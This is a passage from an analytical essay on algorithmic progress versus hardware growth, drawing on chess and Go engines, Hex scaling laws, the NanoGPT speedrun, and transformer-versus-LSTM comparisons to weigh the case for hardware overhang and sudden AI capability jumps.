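Using published curves adds further errors, because the curves rarely reach the maximum scores that the same papers report. The shortfall is particularly large for DQN, which makes the starting point look worse and later progress look larger. The figures also leave out the play that researchers used while developing an agent. OpenAI, for instance, kept changing its Dota 2 agent during training, and retraining the finished design from the beginning took less than a third as long.

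The trend also cannot go on for long. Dorner makes this point with Walker Walk, a task in which an agent learns to make a simulated two-legged figure walk. The amount of play needed for a moderate score halved every five months. At that rate, a single frame would be enough within six and a half years, but no agent could learn to walk from one frame. The slower Atari trend must end too, and we can learn little from it about how much inefficiency researchers have left to remove.

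### Measuring chess programs

Chess offers a much longer record and a common scale. The Elo rating system, named after its inventor, gives each player a number so that the difference d between two players predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player should score 64% against an opponent rated 100 points lower, 76% against one rated 200 points lower, and 91% against one rated 400 points lower. Only differences between ratings matter, so the same program can have different ratings on different lists. The scale also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

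A traditional chess program searches possible sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. A faster computer lets it examine more positions, so it plays better with the same code. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, tried to separate this effect from better software. The best programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades. Grace estimated how much of this gain came from faster hardware and attributed the rest to software.

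Estimates of how much hardware adds vary a lot. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other, changing only how far ahead they searched. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points up to a rating of 2,000, and less above that. An extra level takes roughly six times the speed, or 2.6 doublings, so each doubling of speed was worth about 77 points. Chess programmers more often quote 60. Better software also made programs stronger. On equivalent hardware, Rybka 4.1 was about 210 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006. Grace concluded that the evidence was noisy but consistent with hardware being responsible for about half of the progress.

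She found similar results in other fields with measurable progress, including Go, factoring large numbers and several kinds of optimization. Gains from software were roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, so software accounted for about a third to a half of the total progress.

The largest jump in the chess record mixes hardware and software gains. In 2008, the top rating of the Swedish Chess Computer Association rose suddenly, just after the association moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores. The move raised ratings by about 120 points on average. At the same time, a strong new version of Rybka took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also show a large jump around then, so the new computer does not explain all of it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* equates the jump to four years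 of progress at the earlier rate, while the group's essay on AGI says five. *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

### New chess programs on old computers

One can also measure software progress by running programs on different machines, instead of estimating what hardware adds. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) explains why new programs should be tested on weaker machines and old programs on stronger ones. He distinguishes software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because it suits larger machines. In his hypothetical example, a new program might beat an old one with 1% of the old computer's power, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new computer's power to catch up. The first result would mean that software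 had improved by a factor of 100 at the old level of play. The additional factor of 100 in the second result would come from adapting to bigger computers.

A forum user called hippke had already run part of this experiment in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). To imitate slower and slower computers, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, could examine. The comparison was with 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chips built specially for chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

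The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used speeds measured on real processors and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary PC programs did not match the world champion on the computers of their time until about 2006, so for roughly nine years home computers were fast enough but nobody had written the program. This is a hardware overhang in the sense of section two, and hippke estimates its size as a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

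The follow-up also lists how Stockfish 8's rating fell as hippke repeatedly halved its search. These are the ratings after every fourth halving, each of which leaves a sixteenth of the positions in the row above:

| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

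Using 16 times more compute adds less than 100 points at the top of the table but almost 900 at the bottom. The exact figures are uncertain, because hippke had the program play slower copies of itself, and such matches tend to exaggerate differences in strength. But the pattern explains why estimates of the value of hardware differ. Extra speed matters enormously when measured on a slow computer, while on a fast one most of the improvement has to come from software.

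### Why the advantage shrinks

In hippke's comparison, Stockfish 8's advantage over older programs was smaller on the slowest machines, such as the 386 processors of the late 1980s. A computer that can examine only a few thousand positions per move limits any program, however well written. Slow hardware limits programs that use neural networks even more. Leela Chess Zero, one such program, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a simulated 1990s Pentium, but Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the compute. A machine with too little memory could not run a large network at all.

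This weakens the case for very large overhangs. If new software works well only on machines like the ones its programmers used, older machines gain less from it. *Measuring hardware overhang* points out that the same problem could affect AI more generally. A future method might depend on a new kind of chip or unusually large memory, and most existing computers would then be of little use for running it.

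The shrinkage may be partly an artefact of the experiment, though. Nobody had optimized Stockfish 8 for a 386, and hippke suspects that it runs a few times slower than it could as a result. Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, because they have to play thousands of them, and they have no reason to care about machines from 1989. A team writing a chess program specifically for a 386 would presumably do better, so the overhang on old machines is probably larger than hippke measured, but nobody knows by how much.

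### One exchange rate between software and compute

The reverse experiment is harder, because old programs lose so badly. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke first tried Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on the same machine. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not estimate how much extra speed Rebel would need to match it. He then took two versions of Stockfish that were closer in strength, Stockfish 3 (2013) and Stockfish 13 (2021), and gave the older one more and more thinking time until they were equally strong.

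Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose about eightfold. These figures can be put on one scale:

- Software was worth a factor of 32, which is five doublings, or one every 19 months.
- Hardware was worth a factor of 8, which is three doublings, or one every 32 months.
- Together they were worth a factor of 256, or eight doublings, and software contributed five of the eight, about 63%.

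The result is similar when measured in Elo ratings. With eight times the compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. Without the extra compute, it was 379 points behind Stockfish 13 on an independent rating list, so hardware closed half of the gap. Stockfish's own team, which tests new versions against old ones, put the gap at 631 points, and by that measure hardware closed 30% of it. hippke therefore concluded that software was responsible for 50 to 70% of the progress.

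The numbers don't fit together perfectly. The first three doublings added 63 points each, so to match the independent list, the other two would have to add 95 each, although each doubling normally adds less than the one before. This is probably because the ratings and the experiment come from different conditions, since hippke tested only very fast games. The factor of 32 might be different in longer games.

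Some of that factor also came indirectly from compute. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which took compute to train. The trained network is easy to copy, and in a match its benefit looks like a pure gain from software. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge of this kind if producing it took more compute than the older program's developers could have obtained. Otherwise, he argued, the experiment would exaggerate what human research had achieved.

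Apart from the neural network, it is hard to name a single idea behind the eight years of progress. A commenter on Christiano's post describes the history of chess programs as a slow accumulation of small tricks, such as more compact ways to store positions and better rules for judging them. Hanson had this kind of progress in mind in his debate with Yudkowsky. The commenter adds that chess may be a misleading case, because people study it for its long and regular record, and a problem solved by one brilliant idea would not have such a record. For some problems, the commenter says, a single paper has reduced the necessary compute by 20 orders of magnitude.

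Grace worried about a bias in the other direction, that abilities with a clear score may improve faster than the broader ones people care about because researchers concentrate on what they can measure. Both concerns seem justified. Chess is probably a poor guide to how often breakthroughs occur, and steady improvement may add up more slowly in other areas than it did in chess.

### Go before and after neural networks

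Go is much harder for a computer than chess because each position allows far more moves and it is difficult to tell who is ahead. Go players often measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player receives as a handicap. According to Grace, programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades, and hardware was again responsible for roughly half of that improvement. A program with twice the computing power won about 65% of its games against an otherwise identical one, and this advantage shrank as both became faster.

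Software could already make a large difference in 2008. In a comparison that year, MoGo, then one of the best Go programs, played as well with 64 simulated games per move as a weaker program called FatMan did with 1,024. MoGo needed only a sixteenth as many simulations, though a simulation may not have taken the same amount of computation in both programs.

AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined the usual search with neural networks that suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning. AlphaGo Zero followed a year later and learned entirely by playing against itself. According to DeepMind's paper, it ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs, whereas the version that had faced Lee used 48. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 100 games to 0.

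AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than AlphaGo while playing on a twelfth of the chips. Judged by the hardware used in play, that is a larger gain from software than any in the chess experiments. It also comes closer than the other cases to what Yudkowsky described, but it combined several changes. DeepMind found that a newer type of network added about 600 Elo points, and that merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero also trained its network on the results of its own search, as MuZero and EfficientZero later did.

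Self-play training takes a great deal of compute on top of what the program uses during play, and a program that trains for longer may need less search during play. Judging AlphaGo Zero fairly therefore requires knowing how much training can substitute for search.

### Trading search for training

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones used the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Hex was convenient because the board can be any size. Another program also already played perfectly on boards this small, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

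In Hex, between random and perfect play, ten times more training compute added about 500 Elo points. Doubling it added about 150, so a player with twice its opponent's training compute should win around 70% of the time, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Jones notes that if two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins, a player who draws twice as many also wins two-thirds of the time. Training in Hex may likewise amount to collecting strategies, with the player who has more of them likelier to have the best one, though Jones presents this only as a suggestive coincidence.

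Each tenfold increase in training compute also let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. If one network examines 64 positions per move, a network trained with ten times the compute needs to examine only about four to match it. More training can no longer replace search once the network plays its first choice without searching.

If this rate held for Go, cutting the search by a factor of 12 would take about eight times as much training compute, with no change in method. That gives a rough idea of how much extra training AlphaGo Zero might have needed to play on its small machine. The rate for Go may well be different, and more training alone would not explain a score of 100 to 0. Still, a program may play well on a modest computer because it was trained on a very large one.

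Jones also looked for sudden jumps in rating, which would be expected if a network discovered some key principle of the game once it had enough compute. Instead, strength rose smoothly with compute on every board size, though Jones cautions that this may be peculiar to Hex, whose rules are very simple. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also found regular scaling in Connect Four and Pentago, but strength grew with compute at a different rate than in Hex. The difference may come from the games or from the design of the networks.

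These experiments tested one method with increasing amounts of compute. They are evidence against sudden jumps in ability during training, but they cannot show what happens when researchers change the method.

### KataGo's fiftyfold saving

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns from self-play as AlphaZero does but needs far less compute because of changes in method.

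| Program | Training hardware | Training time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (main Go run) | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook's replication) | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 13 to 14 days | About 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo | About 27 V100 GPUs | 19 days | About 1.4 GPU-years |

KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's final strength with about a fiftieth of the GPU time. Both programs trained on the same type of chip, and KataGo's final network was the same size as ELF OpenGo's, so faster hardware explains none of the difference. AlphaZero's total is not directly comparable because it trained on TPUs, not GPUs. The factor depends on the baseline, and Wu claims only that KataGo was at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, another open-source program. This is still one of the clearest examples of a software gain, because KataGo saved compute as well as time, which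 few of the Atari agents did.

Wu achieved it with a collection of techniques, one of which balances thorough search against the number of games played in self-play training. The network needs thoroughly searched positions to learn good moves, but it also needs many finished games to learn who is winning, since each game provides only one result. Searching thoroughly on every turn would limit the number of games. KataGo therefore searches thoroughly on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and it learns only from the thoroughly searched positions.

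For most of the main run, KataGo searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, examining up to 1,000 positions, and quickly on the rest, examining up to 200. The average turn therefore took at most 0.25 × 1,000 + 0.75 × 200 = 400 positions. For the same amount of search, KataGo could play 2.5 times as many games as with a thorough search on every turn. Only a quarter of the turns produced training positions, but because there were 2.5 times as many turns, the number of training positions fell by 37.5% rather than 75%.

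Another technique gives the network more to learn from each game. AlphaZero learns only whether it won or lost. KataGo also predicts the final score and who will control each of the 361 points on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, training can directly correct its prediction for that corner. EfficientZero similarly gained a lot by learning to predict the next screen as well as the reward. Wu also changed KataGo's network so that each part of it could take the whole board into account, trained it to predict the opponent's reply, and gave it extra information about the rules of Go.

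KataGo is strong evidence that software can reduce the compute needed for a given level of play by a large factor. Its main techniques all made similar contributions in tests, so it is weak evidence that such gains come from a single missing insight. Several of the ideas had appeared in earlier Go programs or in image recognition. It is uncertain how well they transfer to other tasks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which tests related methods on limited hardware, notes that the best division of compute depends on the game. Chess may benefit more from well-searched positions, and Go from a larger number of finished games.

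A commenter on Christiano's post reports that KataGo, running on a single CPU core and playing its network's first suggestion without further search, reaches the rank of a strong amateur, a level that older programs could not reach even on large clusters. By this account, ordinary computers had been capable of far better Go for years. But the commenter credits new hardware more than new algorithms, because the search methods were old and the network could not have been trained on the machines of 20 years earlier. The overhang therefore existed only for playing, and even a perfect description of KataGo's method would have been of little use in the 1990s without the trained network.

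KataGo's developers kept training networks after they had matched ELF OpenGo with a fiftieth of the compute. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on finding weaknesses in KataGo, puts the training behind its later networks at more than 15,000 days on a V100 GPU or the equivalent. That is about 41 GPU-years, 29 times as much as the original run and more than half of what ELF OpenGo used. These networks are stronger than the original, but the improvement took both better methods and much more compute.

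## Tests on language models with the hardware held fixed

KataGo and most of the stronger Atari agents improved by combining modest techniques. But the forecasters' argument is mainly about more general systems, and language models are the closest to those today. A public contest has held the hardware fixed for one small language model since 2024.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in the contest, called the NanoGPT speedrun, try to train a language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on web text that it has not trained on. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 means a typical p of about 1 in 27. The target loss comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who in 2024 reproduced the smallest, 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language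 model. His program took 45 minutes.

By January 2025 the record was 3 minutes, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. It stayed close to that until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, counts 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record was about 86 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports that a student team reached 81.2 seconds in May, and a social media post by Wang (2026) gives 77.34 seconds for June, which is 35 times faster than Karpathy's program. Training became 15 times faster in the first eight months, then a further 2.3 times faster over the next seventeen.

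The contest's best-known invention is an optimizer called Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the network. The numbers in each layer form a matrix, and an ordinary update changes that matrix strongly in a few directions and hardly at all in others. Muon evens out the update so that all directions change by similar amounts. It was later used to train two far larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

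Most records came from simpler changes. One contributor made training 30% faster just by switching to FlexAttention, a new software library for attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones. Another lowered a cap on the model's outputs from 30 to 15, and a third installed a newer version of the underlying software.

METR sorted all the records by where the idea came from and how hard it was to see. The gains multiply, so the total gain of 31 times up to March 2026 breaks down into a factor of 6.7 from techniques that contributors imported unchanged, 3.0 from techniques they adapted and 1.6 from ones they invented. Shallow and moderate ideas account for a factor of 21, and deep ones, including Muon, for about 1.5. METR made these judgments with the help of an AI coding assistant, and another reader might classify the ideas differently. The records also omit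 failed experiments. The student team in May ran dozens of them before finding a change to the attention layers that saved 0.6 seconds.

Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, had AI assistants estimate the number of operations behind each record. By these estimates, almost the whole speedup came from fewer operations, and everything else, including keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. Karpathy's program already used the GPUs well, so there was little idle capacity for the contestants to recover. BTR's gain on Atari was different, because Rainbow had left nearly all of its GPU's capacity unused.

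The speedrun therefore shows a large saving in compute on identical hardware. It does not show how good a model the faster program could produce in 45 minutes, because every run stops at the same loss.

The contest's 31-fold gain in 22 months is more than sixfold a year, but METR found that the first 20 records mostly brought an old-fashioned program up to date with published research. Gundlach counts from the original GPT-2 in 2019 instead and gets about 1.6-fold a year. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, acknowledges that some of the tricks may work only on small models. Training curves show only slightly smaller gains for a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 124 million, but current models are far larger.

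### Adding one change at a time

Each speedrun record builds on the ones before it, so the history does not show how much each change helps by itself. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested several well-known changes separately. They trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. Then they added one change at a time to the plain model and calculated each change's compute-equivalent gain from the number of steps the changed model took to reach the plain model's final loss.

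| Change | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data within the GPU) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three above together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the finished model runs) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |

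FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320 by using the chip better, without reducing the number of steps.

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent, meaning they help at every scale. They call the last two compute-dependent, because they harmed the smaller model but barely harmed the larger one. The figures fit this division only loosely. The combined gain of the supposedly independent changes fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither of the dependent changes reached a gain of 1. One entry is also inconsistent with the definition of the gain. The larger model with sparse attention finished with a lower loss than the plain model, 3.418 against 3.542, so its gain should be above 1.

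The evidence that the biggest advances need scale comes from older publications instead. The paper that introduced the transformer compared its translation results with those of earlier systems. One of these had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations and the transformer 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of 23. Another comparison in the same paper gives about 50. In Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, one of the team guesses that such compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain in language models. (He gives the test model's size as 165 million parameters, while the paper lists the two sizes above.)

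Testing changes one by one at full scale is too expensive, but finished models allow a rough comparison. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800 chips, a restricted version of the H100. The largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, 11 times as many, and performed about as well or worse. However, the two companies used different training text, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures.

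### Two lines with different slopes

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To explain this estimate, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations of that period on small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but combining all the changes in one model gave a factor of only 7.9.

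They then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running memory. They trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

C is the training compute, and 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the part of the loss above 1.9 falls along a straight line for each network, and the transformer's line is steeper. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with compute C. The gain is roughly C^0.28 / 4,200.

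| Compute | LSTM's loss | Transformer's loss | Compute the transformer needs to match the LSTM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 3.6 with every hundredfold increase in compute, even if the transformer itself doesn't change. Below about 10¹³ operations, where the lines cross, the LSTM would be the better choice. A researcher who compared the two on a very small compute budget could easily have concluded that the transformer was worthless.

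The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much the speedrun's saving could improve a model. If a developer put a 28-fold saving back into training, the part of the loss above 1.9 would shrink by a factor of 28^0.093, or about 1.36, so the loss would fall from 3.28 to about 2.9. The speedrun's second track has a target of 2.92, which corresponds to a GPT-2 with 350 million parameters. On this estimate, a 28-fold gain in efficiency on fixed hardware would improve performance by about one model size in the GPT-2 family. The curve comes from different training text, and the estimate depends on the speedrun's tricks still working in a larger model, so the true figure could be noticeably better or worse.

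The second scale-dependent change concerns how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more text. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of it into the network. With a hundred times more compute, a developer following that advice would make the network about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, the Chinchilla paper showed that both should grow about equally, which here means roughly tenfold each. The two recommendations barely differ at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested, but the difference grows with the budget.

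The results, extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 (about 10²² operations), give a total gain of 3,360 times, or 11.7 doublings. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer accounts for 8.5 of these doublings, the Chinchilla correction for 1.9, and everything else for 1.4. The first two changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 has an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093, so the other changes hardly affected the slope.

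This seems to fit Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few deep ideas much better than the speedrun or KataGo does. But Yudkowsky expected a deep idea to substitute for hardware, and most of the transformer's gain went only to people who kept buying more hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from chips over ten years at the pace of Moore's law.

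### How far the result can be trusted

The experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters in a transformer and final runs of three days on eight GPUs. Extending the curves to 10²² operations takes them about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs, so a small error in the slopes has a large effect. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even when the curves still match the measured losses at 10¹⁶. The two changes account for most of the gain across that range, so the estimate of their share is more robust than the estimate of the total.

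Tuning could also distort the comparison, as it did with Rainbow. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. As a precedent, they note that many researchers long considered a simple optimizer called SGD much worse than the usual one for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the difference. The Chinchilla figure is also uncertain, because it assumes that developers had followed Kaplan's advice, and for many models it is unknown whether they had.

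A bigger problem is that two scale-dependent changes in eleven years are too few to predict much about the next one. The study also took its figures for several important developments from the literature instead of testing them. One is the mixture of experts, a network design that uses only a few of its parts for each token. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant gain of a factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, one of 7 at 10²² operations and the other of 20 at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. If they are right, the original study understates how much of the progress depended on scale.

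The tests don't include any reasoning models. These models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and developers train them by rewarding correct final answers. Forethought thinks reasoning models are probably the largest single advance of the last few years. The gain from them may well depend on scale too, since a model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

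In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho (2026) observes that language models improved over the previous year although the compute used to train them hardly grew. Scale-dependent changes cannot easily explain this, because their gains increase only when compute does. Ho thinks better training data is a likelier cause.

### What a late discovery would be worth

One could read these results as evidence against the idea that software alone could make AI far more capable. Using an earlier and higher set of figures from Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought estimates that if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have grown 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Nearly all of even this slower progress would have come from the transformer.

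But the fixed hardware in the forecasters' argument is today's hardware. In the table above, discovering the transformer gives a laboratory limited to 10¹⁶ operations a gain of 7 times, while one that already has 10²² immediately gains 340 times without new chips. An idea of this kind becomes more valuable the longer it goes unnoticed, which is what a hardware overhang requires. Forethought argues that larger budgets may likewise open up methods that are useless at present scales, so past progress at small scales could be a poor guide to how much is left to find.

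Such an idea would also become harder to miss as computers grow. Forethought considers what would have happened if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built version might then beat the LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one, so some researcher would probably have stumbled on it long before. The commenter on Byrnes's forecast similarly argued that large computers make crude versions of an idea useful early. Scale dependence therefore makes a large jump possible on existing machines, but it also shortens the time an idea that could produce one would stay undiscovered. Forethought concludes that scale dependence could support either side and leaves open which effect is stronger.

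Ho leans towards the sceptics. He writes that a method could in principle greatly improve performance at a fixed training budget, but that if such methods were easy to find, researchers would probably have found them already. This argument is weaker for methods that look unpromising in small tests, since few groups can afford to try many ideas on a large scale.

### How much efficiency improves each year

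Estimates of the yearly gain for language models range from a factor of about 1.6 to a factor of 20. Ho's overview collects several of these estimates, by Ho and colleagues, by Scher, and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. All of them are based on published models rather than new experiments.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, from the speedrun | Small GPT-2 models since 2019, same training text | 1.6 |
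| Patel and Han (2026) | Experiments up to 10¹⁹ operations, design and data | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Notable models, 2012 to 2023, mostly extrapolated | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Published models, before any fine-tuning | 3 (range 1.5 to 64) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Published models | 3 (2 to 40) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Published models, several benchmarks | 6 (2 to 50) |
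| Ho's own best guess | All training, including later stages | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Scher (2025) | Published models, mainly recent | 20 (2 to 200) |

The low figures come from controlled experiments at small scale, where changes that depend on scale help little. The high figures come from comparing finished models, which is an unreliable method. GPT-5 appeared about a month after a rival, Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. That gap reflects a difference in how efficiently the two companies work. Counting it as progress over time would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or a gain of 5¹² (more than 200 million) in a year. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could make the yearly rate up to nine times slower.

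Data explains another part of the spread. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took one model design and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of them and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text collections gave a gain of a factor of 12.0, and newer designs 3.7. Combining the newest design with the newest text gave about 15, much less than the 44 expected from multiplying the separate gains. Training on newer text doesn't require new hardware, but filtering web pages more carefully is very different from finding a missing insight into learning. The benefit of better text may also shrink in large models, which have more capacity to spare for mediocre text.

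Some training data also takes compute to produce, which is easy to overlook. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model.

The choice of baseline can determine whether efficiency appears to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, assuming that their advantage over transformers is a constant factor of 2. Someone using LSTMs as the baseline could therefore measure rapid progress for years after researchers had stopped finding anything new.

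Dollar costs are easier to understand, but they also reflect cheaper hardware. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that training a model as good as the largest GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in early 2026, a 600-fold drop. Gundlach estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024. Removing that effect leaves a drop of about 60-fold from software and data, or 1.8-fold a year, which is close to the low end of the table.

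Ho defends his higher guess of 10 by saying it covers everything that goes into current models, including the later training stages that the small experiments omit. But he also doubts it, because at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released nearly six years earlier, and the two designs do not look different enough to explain that. The low figures are better evidence on the narrower question of what new learning methods have achieved at a fixed budget.

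### Code that AI systems write, and software around a model

AI systems have begun to contribute to such gains. METR counts four speedrun records that an AI agent shares with a human contributor. None required a deep idea, though one agent noticed that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting for months. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger attempt, on a version of the contest where only the optimizer and related settings may change. Two AI agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and reduced the best result by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

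Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported a much steeper trend in June 2026. Within a year, the speedup that its models achieved on a training program rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold. The speedup measures how well the models optimize code, but it also depends on how much waste the original program contained. Karpathy's baseline for the speedrun contained little, so the speedrun's 35-fold speedup is not comparable with Anthropic's 52-fold one. As in the speedrun, the gain is in training time, not in what the trained model can do.

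Changing the software around a model did raise its score on games in a result from September 2026. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 with two sets of surrounding software. The model scored 62.7% with the standard set and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The trained model was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the surrounding software. However, such software can also make a model process far more text for each move, which can help it much as a deeper search helps a chess program. The comparison therefore holds compute fixed only if both runs cost about the same. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score when comparing the model with others.

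## Diminishing returns and the computing power that research needs

People found every improvement described so far through years of work and many trial runs. Sceptics object that good ideas may become harder to find as a field matures, and that testing them may take so much compute that extra ideas are of little use without extra chips. Both objections are strongest against a loop in which AI systems keep improving themselves. The second also applies to a single lucky discovery, because someone has to recognise it, and that can take compute.

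### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy catches come first, and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields grew 15% more slowly. By 2014, the chip industry needed 18 times as much research as in 1971 to keep up Moore's law, a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

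Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty because the problems themselves become harder, whoever works on them. He accepts that this may not matter much for research only slightly beyond current knowledge, but argues that over many rounds of self-improvement, even a small decline in each round would add up to a large one. He also applies the logic of Amdahl's law to research, arguing that a single step that nobody can speed up would limit the speed of the whole process.

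He also argues that capability grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential growth in compute has brought linear improvement at best. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

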